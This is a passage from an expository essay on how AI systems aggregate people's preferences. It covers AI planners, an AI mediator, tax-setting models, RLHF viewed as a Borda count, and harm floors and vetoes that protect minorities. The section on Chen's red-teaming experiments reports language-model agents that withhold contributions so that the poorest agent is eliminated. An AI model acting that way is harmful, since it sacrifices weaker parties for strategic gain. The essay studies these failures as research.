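The planner's policy was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitated its main features. A fraction w of the pool goes to everyone equally, and the rest goes to players in proportion to what they returned in the previous round. The fraction depends on the size of the pool, R:

w = (R / 200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone receives the same amount. At 95% full, w is about 0.32, and at 90% it is about 0.10. The rule therefore rewards contributors until the pool has almost recovered, then includes everyone again.

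Real players earned about as much under this rule as under the original planner, with less inequality. The researchers then trained a new planner on all the data they had collected. Players earned more under it than under the simple rule, but again with more inequality. They still considered the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

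The experiment doesn't establish that people will give up some total income for a more equal division, though they may. The ratings came from separate groups, so nobody tried both rules and chose between them. The researchers also explained to players how the simple rule worked, but told those under the AI planner only that it aimed to make all players as much money as possible. People may have preferred a rule they understood. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a planner that maximises total earnings will also win approval, even in a game where everyone starts with equal wealth.

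### A mediator that drafts common ground

Some AI systems look for a statement that a group can accept, rather than a way to divide money. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes one called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, then showed the group the winning statement. Members wrote criticisms of it, and the system drafted revisions.

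The election method picks the statement that would beat every rival in a head-to-head vote, if there is one, so the system's target is a form of majority approval. Dissenters can criticise a statement before the final draft but can't veto it. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while keeping to the majority's position. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

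An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), tested whether it matters whose opinions the system is given. The researchers secretly left out some members' opinions when generating a statement. Those members were more likely to disagree with the result, which suggests that the system was finding points that individual members cared about, as well as writing something bland enough for anyone to accept.

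Acknowledging dissenters is easier in a statement than in a tax. The majority gives up very little by including a sentence that recognises the minority's concern, and both sides can feel that the sentence represents them. If a group has to decide who pays 5 and who receives 2, better wording won't change how much the losers lose. The experiment is good evidence that an AI mediator can avoid ignoring dissenters, but it doesn't show that a mediator would get them compensated.

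### AI systems that set taxes

Tax planners have mostly worked with simulated taxpayers. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained a planner to set income taxes for simulated workers who gathered materials, traded them and built houses. Its main objective was productivity multiplied by equality:

score = (total income) × (1 − G × N / (N − 1)),

where G is the Gini coefficient and N the number of workers. The researchers reported that the planner improved this trade-off by 16% compared with a well-known formula from tax theory.

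The objective looks like an even-handed compromise, but it doesn't count everyone equally. With a little algebra, the score turns out to be a weighted sum of incomes in which each person's weight is proportional to the number of people who are richer. For four workers, from poorest to richest, it is

score = 2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0·x₄.

Giving the richest worker an extra coin, or taking one away, doesn't change the planner's score as long as that worker remains the richest, because the change in equality exactly cancels the change in total income. The planner limits taxes on the richest worker only because heavily taxed workers work less, which leaves less to redistribute. The richest worker is therefore in much the same position as the rich player in the investment game. The objective fails the Pareto test in the weak sense that a gain to one person alone may leave the score unchanged.

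In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models as both the tax planner and the taxpayers. They simulated up to 100 workers, each with an invented biography and a skill level based on US income data, who chose how many hours to work. The planner tried to maximise the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax. Its tax schedule scored 93% better on this measure than the current US federal rates. The figure reflects simulated workers' opinions about simulated incomes, so it does not estimate what the schedule would do in the United States.

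Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner each year. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into the job, though nobody had programmed them to form a fixed majority. They kept their utilities at around 8,000, while the third worker's stayed about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues call this a textbook case of "tyranny of the masses".

It is also a single small simulation. In a group of three, any two people who agree are a majority. Some of the gap could reflect differences in skill, since workers keep the skill they start with. The right comparison would be with how the same worker fared under an unelected planner. All the workers ran on one fairly small language model, whose training data presumably included a good deal about majority tyranny. In a run with 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year, and welfare rose under good planners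 and drifted under bad ones. That looks more like Dahl's shifting coalitions, but the two runs can't show which pattern is typical.

### Rules that AI agents evolve or vote for

Two papers from 2026 ask what rules groups of AI agents should live under. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* describes an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a list of rules and keeps the versions that score best. Six agents on a grid gather materials for two building projects, and every ten turns an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least. The score is

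S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict.

The researchers included survival in the score out of concern for the worst-off. But the overseer eliminates four of the six agents whatever the rules are, so at most a third can survive. All the agents died under a deliberately hostile list of rules, but every other list tested reached that limit, so survival added the same 0.1 to each of the other scores. The best evolved rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for a list that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. The whole gain came from productivity, which rose from 30% to 91%. A term for the worst-off can't influence the search if no available rule changes how many of them survive.

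In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared evolved rules with rules that the agents adopted by majority vote. One of their three environments closely resembled Koster and colleagues' first game. Six agents received 10 tokens each per round, and the game multiplied whatever they put into a shared pool and divided it equally. The researchers evolved the rules for a multiplier of 1.5 and then applied them unchanged at lower multipliers.

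| Pool multiplier | No rules | Rules by majority vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish those who didn't. Under full contribution, each agent gets back 15 tokens with a multiplier of 1.5, but only 7.5 with a multiplier of 0.75. Since that is less than the 10 each agent could have kept, repealing the rule would then be a Pareto improvement. The agents could not repeal it, because the researchers had fixed it in advance. Agents who voted on their own rules could see the current multiplier and adjust. An outside designer may find better rules than the group would, but the people living under those rules need some way to object when circumstances change.

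Niranjani and colleagues also report that in 30 runs, agents who voted on their own rules never proposed costly punishment, in which one agent pays to make a free rider lose more. They think a group is reluctant to legislate sanctions against its own members. This does not show that such groups are generally lenient towards minorities. One of the voted rules they quote imposes a 5% penalty on agents who contribute too little, and agents could pay to punish each other in only ten of the 30 runs.

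The results are harsher when a vote decides directly who must bear a loss. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) gave three AI agents unequal shares of 12 units and asked them to contribute enough in total to reach a target. If they fell short, the rule in force eliminated a randomly drawn agent, the poorest, the richest, or whoever the agents voted out. A fifth rule eliminated nobody before the last round, then eliminated all three agents if the group had still not reached the target. Chen ran almost 34,000 games with seven language models.

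With five of the seven models, voting eliminated more agents than the random draw did. It eliminated the same number with one model and slightly fewer with the other. With GPT-5.1, voting eliminated an average of 76% of agents, compared with 40% for the draw. Chen's explanation is that agents facing a vote hold back contributions to use as bargaining power and then eliminate someone whose resources the group needed, which makes the target harder to reach.

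The rule against the poorest shows most clearly how a minority can be eliminated when its cooperation is unnecessary. If the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the two richer agents can reach it without the poorest. They can also contribute nothing in the first round, let the rule eliminate the poorest agent, and then meet the target themselves. Depending on the model, this rule eliminated a poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games. One agent reasoned that contributing nothing would ensure that another agent remained the poorest and was eliminated.

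The wording of the rule mattered as well as its effects. In a one-round game, GPT-5.1 agents eliminated the poorest member 22% of the time when the text didn't identify who would bear the loss, and 81% of the time when it did, although the payoffs were identical. Over repeated rounds, the agents worked out the hidden rule from who disappeared, so anonymity only delayed the targeting. The safest rule varied among the seven models tested, so a designer who tested a rule on one group of agents could not assume that it would protect the poorest member of another. All seven models date from before 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

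## What reward models trained on pooled human preferences maximise

In most of those experiments, the researchers chose a target and wrote it down. Developers who train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often don't, but RLHF still produces a single target when people disagree. Since 2023, researchers have worked out fairly precisely what that target is.

### From comparisons to a policy

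RLHF turns many people's preferences into one policy in three steps:

1. **Comparisons.** Labellers see a prompt and two answers, and choose the better answer. The developer pools their choices, usually without using any information about who made each one.
2. **Reward.** The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer x a reward r(x), so that the rewards predict the labellers' choices as well as possible. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which x beats y with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.
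3. **Policy.** The developer trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The best policy gives answer x a probability proportional to π₀(x) × e^(s·r(x)), where π₀(x) is its probability under the starting model. The strength s is larger when the penalty is weaker.

The second step erases disagreement between people. If 60% of people always choose x and 40% always choose y, the Bradley-Terry model treats them as one person who chooses x 60% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, and the third step trains the chatbot to please that user.

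Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO ranks answers by the same rule, so it has the same problem.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

That rule is the Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option below it. The option with the most points wins. Equivalently, the rule ranks options by how often a random voter prefers them to a random alternative.

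Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers in this order, given unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any reward to any answer. The proof assumes that labellers compare every pair of answers equally often. If the fitted model predicted fewer wins for an answer than that answer actually had, raising its reward would improve the fit. So at the best fit, every answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, so answers with more wins must have higher rewards. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players.

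The Borda count doesn't match any of the three tests, though it is a reasonable voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. The reward model therefore scores red highest, although blue would beat red by three votes to two.

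The same example shows why a high Borda score doesn't imply a Pareto improvement. Changing to red benefits all five people if the current colour is green, but makes three of them worse off if it is blue. Red has the same score either way, because the Borda count doesn't take the status quo into account.

A reward model trained on pooled preferences can miss the option with the highest total welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to most users and very valuable to the rest, but RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

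When choices are noiseless, an option's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings. Someone who barely cares about the options therefore has as much influence as someone whose education depends on them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also be an advantage, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda voting also rewards dishonesty. If two of blue's three supporters pretended to like green more than red, blue would win with 6 points to red's 5. Labellers who want to influence a chatbot could do the same.

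### Noisy choices reveal how much people care

Real labellers sometimes choose the answer they like less. They probably do this less often when they care more about the difference, so how often they do it gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 0.1 units of utility, and 40% prefer B by 0.9. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, picking A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−βd), where d is A's utility minus B's for that user and β is the precision of their choices. At β = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfect consistency.

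| Precision β | A's supporters choose A | B's supporters choose A | A's share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 43% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Precision measures how consistently people act on their preferences, which stay the same throughout this example. At a precision of 1, the reward model scores B, which has the higher total, above A, the majority's choice. The ranking reverses at a precision of about 16, so A scores higher at a precision of 20.

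At low precision, the chance that someone chooses an answer rises above 50% almost in proportion to how strongly they prefer it. With β = 1, a preference of 0.1 raises the chance by 2.5 percentage points, and a preference of 0.9 raises it by 21 points, more than eight times as much. Counting wins is then nearly the same as adding up utilities. At a higher precision of β = 20, the weaker preference already raises the chance by 38 points. The stronger one can't raise it by more than 50, so it counts for only 1.3 times as much, and counting wins is close to counting how many people prefer each answer.

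Suppose the residents of the five-household street compare every pair of options among rules M, K and P and the status quo. If their choices are almost random, the reward model ranks the options by total gain: K, P, the status quo, M. If their choices are noiseless, the order is P, M, the status quo, K. K drops from first to last, and M rises above the status quo even though it makes the street poorer.

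A developer who writes clearer instructions or removes careless labellers raises the precision, and can therefore make the reward model worse at maximising total welfare. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also reduce several people's labels for a comparison to a single majority verdict before fitting the reward. The reward model then ranks answers by how many rivals each beats in a majority vote, so the size of each majority no longer matters either.

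The shift matters only when the larger group and the group with stronger preferences favour different answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. These conditions may often hold for disagreements about style, but they fail when one side has much more at stake.

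### The choice of comparisons

An answer's score also depends on which other answers the developer compares it with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of users and three answers. The first answer has an average utility of 4.5, the second 5 and the third 4. When the third makes up 2% of the answers that labellers see, the second ranks first, as it should. Raising that share to 4% puts the first answer on top, even though labellers still see the first two equally often.

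Shirali and colleagues also looked for this effect in survey data from the Pew Research Center. They estimated the preferences of different groups on 1,519 questions and calculated how a Borda count would rank the options. For 306 questions, some change in how often each option appeared would alter the ranking, and for 136 it would change the winner. These elections are simulated from survey answers, but they suggest the problem is fairly common.

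The dependence is worse when majority preferences form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that RLHF can then choose a different answer depending on which pairs are in the data. If the street's residents compare only M with P and P with K, the reward model ranks M first and K last, although a majority prefers K to M.

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, which can distort the ranking. Suppose an AI system drafts six versions of the repair proposal P and one each of M, K and the status quo, and residents make noiseless choices between every pair. Most of the comparisons for each version of P are then ties with the other versions, while M wins three votes out of five against each of the six. M rises to first place because the system drafted too many versions of a better rule. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy from Procaccia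 and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer then has to decide which answers count as similar.

### How closely the policy follows the reward

A reward model only ranks the answers, and the optimisation strength s determines how often the chatbot gives each one. With a precision of 20 in the two-answer example, A's reward is 0.114 higher than B's. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, then at s = 1 the trained chatbot gives A 53% of the time, the same as A's share of comparisons. At s = 10 it gives A 76% of the time, and at s = 50 it gives every user A more than 99% of the time.

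Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general result for a model that simply answers with its fitted probabilities, as at s = 1. Averaged over all queries, it affects everyone's welfare exactly as if the system answered each query by drawing a labeller at random and copying their choice. The result assumes that:

- each query is a choice between two options;
- each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the options;
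- training and deployment use the same mix of queries;
- the fitting procedure has converged.

Under these assumptions, a minority's preferred answer is chosen about as often as the minority's share of the labels. This protects the minority better than majority rule does, but not in proportion to how much it stands to gain or lose. Suppose one answer gives 99 people a benefit of 0.001 each and causes one person a loss of 1. The net loss is about 0.9, but if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, a random labeller picks that answer 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when a small group cares strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, following a random labeller's choice can deliver an arbitrarily small share of the achievable welfare. They did not generally find this pattern in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley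 problems.

They also show that when choices are noiseless, labellers can't gain by lying to such a system. This is consistent with the finding that Borda voting rewards dishonesty, because the two results concern different values of s. If a system copies a random labeller, my label on a query matters only when the system draws me, so I should choose the answer I want. If it always gives the answer with the highest reward, I can help my favourite by voting against its closest rival in other comparisons.

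### What comparisons can't reveal

A developer can't work out which option maximises total welfare from anonymous comparisons alone, whatever formula they use. Suppose there are two populations, both with a precision of 20. In the first, described above, 60% prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.9. In the second, everybody prefers A by 0.0057. A wins 52.8% of comparisons in both, so if each person makes one anonymous choice, the two datasets look identical, however large they are. But B is better on average in the first population, while A is better for everyone in the second.

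Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility for noiseless choices, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to a wide class of noisy choices. It holds because a person's chance of choosing an answer is not proportional to how strongly they prefer it. If it were, the share of wins would give the average preference directly.

Knowing which labels come from the same person makes it much easier to tell the two populations apart. If people answered the same question twice, independently, 87% of the first population would give the same answer both times, but only 50% of the second. In practice they would remember their first answer, so researchers instead link each person's answers to different questions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to recover their whole distribution.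 The time people take to choose may also show how much they care.

Shirali and colleagues found a method that has one person from each type of user label the same pair and keeps only the unanimous verdicts. Each person's odds of choosing A are e^βd, and independent odds multiply, so the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are e raised to β times the sum of their preferences. That sum is the total that could not be recovered from the pooled data. In the example, a panel would have three supporters of A and two of B. With a precision of 20, it would be unanimous for B about once in 590 comparisons and almost never for A, so the method correctly identifies B as better in total. The drawback is that it discards nearly all the data. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of user, any consistent method that trains the policy directly has to discard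 every comparison on which the types disagree.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was trained on the preferences of simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length conversations. An ordinary reward model matched the users' true average preference on 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels matched it on 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The improvement was fairly small, at least for preferences this mild.

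### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues asked how much welfare a method can lose when it uses only comparisons. They measure this by the method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost, and 10 means users might get only a tenth of what was possible. In the two-answer example, suppose everyone's less preferred answer is worth 0 to them. A then gives an average utility of 0.06 and B gives 0.36, so choosing A delivers a sixth of the achievable average.

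They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every user chooses with the same precision β. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β.

| Precision β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
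|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when labellers mostly see comparisons that include an answer the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers the chatbot can realistically choose between. If the developer also chooses which answers to pair together, instead of drawing each one independently, the distortion has no limit. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

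The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between two chatbots. The top-ranked chatbot is roughly the Borda winner, and users might on average be much better off with another.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the penalty. It treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. A policy wins by producing answers that people prefer to its opponent's. No rival beats the resulting policy in more than half of comparisons. Voting theorists call such a solution a maximal lottery because it may be a random choice among several options.

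If one answer beats every other in a head-to-head vote, Nash learning always gives that answer. In the colour example it picks blue. With only two options it picks the one that wins more comparisons, so in the example with A and B it makes the same mistake as RLHF at a precision of 20.

Nash learning differs more from RLHF when majority preferences form a cycle. On the street, if the residents choose without noise, the maximal lottery picks M with probability 60%, and K and P with probability 20% each. M gets the largest share because it beats P, and because K, the only option that beats M, loses badly to P. The lottery's average total gain is 0.6, compared with 3 for P, which the Borda count would choose. Under the lottery, the last two households lose an average of 3.4 each. Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, but it can still do worse in a particular case, and it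 protects losers no better.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have its own reward. Real reward models have to generalise to answers nobody has labelled, so they calculate rewards from an answer's features, which can lead to stranger failures.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features and asked whether different ways of fitting the weights satisfy two basic conditions. Unanimity requires that an answer everyone prefers to another gets a higher reward. Majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the rewards follow that ranking.

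| Method | Unanimity | Majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting everyone's choices, as Bradley-Terry does | fails | fails |
| Fitting only the majority's choice on each pair | fails | satisfies |
| Ge and colleagues' alternative | satisfies | satisfies |

The first row covers a wide range of fitting methods, and the failures occur even with complete data on everyone's rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with an example that needs only one labeller. Suppose answers differ in detail and politeness, and the labeller gives politeness twice as much weight as detail. The first answer is much more detailed than the second and equally polite. The third is very slightly less detailed than the second and very slightly more polite. The labeller ranks the first answer highest, then the third, then the second.

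If the size of the reward model's weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because two of the three comparisons involve a big difference in detail. The model then ranks the second answer above the third, even though its only labeller preferred the third. With several labellers, this can happen without an explicit limit, because their disagreements penalise large weights in the same way.

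More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network of fixed width with bounded weights. They also show that unanimity holds for weighted sums of features if the comparisons in the data cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all involve differences of the same size, though majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

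Ge and colleagues' alternative keeps the data and changes the method. It counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority vote, then gives first place to the answer with the highest count among those that some set of weights could rank first. It fills the remaining places in the same way, and never ranks an answer below one that everybody considers worse. The method also guarantees that an answer most people rank first comes first, and that a winner can't lose by becoming more popular. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead writes the conditions as inequalities and solves for weights that satisfy them all, when such weights exist.

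*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, who found that RLHF follows the majority when each comparison has only one labeller. Using one labeller per comparison is common in practice, but one person's label is weak evidence of what most people want.

Unanimity failures are probably rare in ordinary training, since large groups seldom agree unanimously. They matter because a method that can overrule a preference everyone shares offers no firm protection to any individual. Passing the unanimity test also guarantees much less than a Pareto improvement does. It ensures only that when everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. The winning answer could still leave someone worse off than before.

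### The data each target needs

A developer who wanted to train for one of the three tests, or for total welfare, would have to collect different information.

| Target | What each person has to provide |
|---|---|
| Majority approval | a considered vote between each pair of options |
| Pareto improvement | whether they would gain or lose compared with the status quo |
| Compensation test | the size of that gain or loss in money |
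| Highest total welfare | the size of that gain or loss, on a scale that applies to everyone |

Majority approval looks closest to what developers already collect, but pooled labels can still misrepresent what the majority prefers. With a precision of 1, A wins only 43% of comparisons even though 60% of users prefer it. The developer would have to ask people to think carefully, or ask each person several related questions, until the labels reflected their actual preferences.

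The Pareto test doesn't require information about how strongly people hold their preferences, but it requires a baseline and a record of which person made each judgement. Suppose a new chatbot's answers beat the old one's in 95% of comparisons. The pooled figure could mean that everyone is better off but people choose wrongly one time in twenty, or that 5% of users are worse off every time. A developer would have to follow individuals across many queries, because someone who dislikes one answer may still be better off overall.

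Measuring total welfare requires preference intensities that can be compared between people. Repeated or linked choices show how strong a person's preference is relative to the noise in their choices. Using this as a common scale assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If they aren't, a careful labeller with little at stake looks the same as a careless one with a lot at stake. Comparisons also show only differences between options, not how well off anyone is, so a target that favours the worst-off person requires more information about people's circumstances.

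Willingness to pay measures preferences in a common unit, money, and people can't bid more than they have. But it would favour richer users, as it favoured the surgeon over the cleaner. In the two-answer example, B's supporters have six times as much at stake in total as A's. If B's supporters are so much poorer that a pound is worth more than six times as much to each of them as to each of A's supporters, A's supporters will still offer more.

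Giving every labeller the same number of points to divide among the questions they care about would remove the effect of wealth. It would also treat everybody as having the same amount at stake overall, so a student who can't afford college without a grant would have no more points than one who finds the information annoying. The first student could at least put all their points on that question, which a single comparison doesn't allow.

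## Ways to protect losers within the objective

Once a developer knows who made each judgement, an optimiser can estimate how each person would fare under each rule. Its objective can then include conditions on individual outcomes as well as the total across people. Methods range from capping each person's loss to having gainers compensate losers, and they need very different information.

### Harm floors

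A harm floor limits how much any person may lose. The optimiser still maximises total welfare, but discards every rule that puts someone below the floor. On the street of five households, if nobody can make transfers, a floor of 0 leaves only P and the status quo, and the optimiser picks P. A floor of −2 also allows K, which has a total of 12, but still excludes M, under which two households lose 5.

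Intermediate values matter when a system can mix rules. A chatbot does this over thousands of queries, and the street could do it by opening the business only in some weeks.

| Floor | Best mix | Average total gain | Average gain of households 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P always | 3 | 0 |
| −0.5 | K a quarter of the time, otherwise P | 5.25 | −0.5 |
| −1 | K half the time, otherwise P | 7.5 | −1 |
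| −2 | K always | 12 | −2 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor acts as extra weight on the people it protects. If Uᵢ is person i's welfare and wᵢ their ordinary weight, the best mix also maximises

(w₁ + η₁)U₁ + (w₂ + η₂)U₂ + … + (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ,

where ηᵢ is zero for anyone above their floor and never negative. With a floor of −1, households 4 and 5 are exactly at the floor, and their extra weight comes to 4.5, or 2.25 each. K then scores 20 − 2 − 2 − 6.5 − 6.5 = 3, the same as P, which is why a mix of the two is optimal. The 4.5 is also the price of the protection, because lowering the floor by 1 would raise the total by 4.5. Unlike the income weights in cost-benefit analysis, nobody chooses these weights in advance. They depend on the available rules, and a new rule that was better than K and hurt nobody would reduce them to zero.

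The guarantee covers a person's average over all the queries the system expects. A chatbot could meet a student's floor by giving her answers she likes to a hundred questions about recipes, while failing to mention a grant that would have paid for college. To prevent this, the designer would need a separate floor for the queries that matter most.

The baseline is also weak, because it is a model that answers at random. A floor of 0 guarantees only that nobody does worse than they would under random answers, so someone well served by the present chatbot could lose a great deal before reaching that floor. The designer could instead set each person's floor at what they would get if the system copied a randomly drawn labeller, or let them fall below the random model by at most 5% of the most they could have gained. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors holds power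 over everyone else, but they leave open who should set them.

One test of floors used data from 2,387 people in five countries who had compared chatbot answers. Without floors, some people ended up worse off than under random answers, whether the system maximised total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or copied a random labeller. With floors, nobody fell below the limit, which the method guarantees, but average welfare dropped further as the floor approached zero. A small number of people accounted for this drop, and removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. A developer who reports only average welfare therefore has a reason to leave such people off the panel, where a floor would not protect them.

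The floors also apply to estimated welfare, not actual welfare. The researchers inferred each person's preferences from about 57 comparisons, and their model correctly predicted about three quarters of the choices they had set aside for testing, so some people the model places above their floor are probably below it.

People can exploit a floor by exaggerating. With a floor of −2, a neighbour who reports a loss of 2.1 instead of 2 switches the street from K to P. If the floor is a percentage of each person's own best outcome, inflating all their preferences equally has no effect, but they could still lie about which answers they dislike.

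### Losses in proportion to the social gain

A fixed floor treats a loss of 2 the same way whether it buys the group a little or a lot. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a "public spirit" constraint, which tolerates larger losses for larger social gains. It accepts a rule if, for every person,

(1 − γ) × (the person's loss) ≤ γ × (the rise in average welfare).

The number γ runs from 0, where nobody may lose anything, to 1, where only the average counts. Under K, each neighbour loses 2 and the street's average rises by 2.4, so K passes if γ is at least 5/11, or about 0.45. M lowers the average and fails at every value of γ. If M gave its three gainers 4 each, it would raise the average by 0.4 while two households lost 5 each, and would pass only if γ were above 0.92.

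This seems closer to how people judge sacrifices than a fixed floor, but it sets no upper limit on losses. With γ at 0.5, a loss of 200 is acceptable if the average rises by 200. The result also depends on who counts as a member of the group. Adding 95 households that K doesn't affect cuts K's average gain to 0.12, and K then needs a γ of about 0.94. The designer chooses γ as well as the baseline, and may overestimate the neighbours' public spirit.

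### Maximising the welfare of the worst-off

Raising a common floor until no rule can meet a higher one leads to the maximin objective, which ranks rules by the welfare of whoever does worst. In the street example, P and the status quo tie because the household that does worst gains 0 under both. Wojtowicz and colleagues break such ties by total welfare, which selects P.

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues applied this objective to language models. Their method sorts labellers into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. The method improved results for minority groups by over 33% compared with RLHF on a single reward model, without making results worse for the majority. However, the researchers had constructed the groups' preferences, so the method had clear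 groups to find.

With real people, a different grouping can change the answer. In the earlier example of twenty residents, rule B gives the members of three blocs of 8, 7 and 5 people gains of −1, 3 and 6 each, while rule D gives everyone a gain of 1. If the system treats each bloc as a group, it chooses D. If it combines the blocs of 8 and 5, perhaps because they live in the same district, B gives that group an average gain of 1.7 and the other group 3. The system then chooses B, although eight people lose from it. A designer can therefore hide losers by grouping them with people who gain. Treating every person as a separate group avoids this but requires far more data on each person.

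Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which reward models don't provide. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves the model's predictions unchanged but can make that group look best off. The designer therefore has to choose a unit and a zero point, such as each group's reward under the present chatbot.

Under maximin, extreme preferences have the most influence. Suppose one rule gives the worst-off group 0 and everyone else 10, and another gives everybody 0.01. Maximin chooses the second, however many people would have gained 10 under the first. A group that dislikes almost everything, or says it does, can decide the outcome alone. A floor is less vulnerable to this because the optimiser stops prioritising a group once it reaches its floor.

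### Vetoes for groups

Floors and maximin need the sizes of people's losses. Veto rules need only each person's ranking of the options and a line between the acceptable and the unacceptable. In the 1980s the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group with 40% of the voters should be able to rule out 40% of the options. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapt this idea to the question of which options a society should permit. Under their rule, k people out of n can block an option if:

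- all k of them find it unacceptable;
- the share of all options that every one of them prefers to it is greater than 1 − k/n.

The disapproval veto core is the set of options that no group can block. The street example has four options if we include the status quo, and we assume that households accept anything that doesn't make them worse off. Two of the five households can block an option if they both prefer more than 60% of the options to it. Households 4 and 5 both prefer the other three options, or 75%, to M, so they can block it. Households 2 and 3 can block K in the same way. Nobody loses under P or the status quo, so both remain. An optimiser that maximised total gain among these permitted options would choose P.

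A single household can't block an option, because it would have to prefer more than 80% of the options to that one, and the three others make up only 75%. So a rule that ruined only the fifth household would stay on the list. In a group of a million users, one person could block an option only if there were more than a million options. This means the veto core protects minorities of a reasonable size but not individuals, and it ignores how much anyone would lose.

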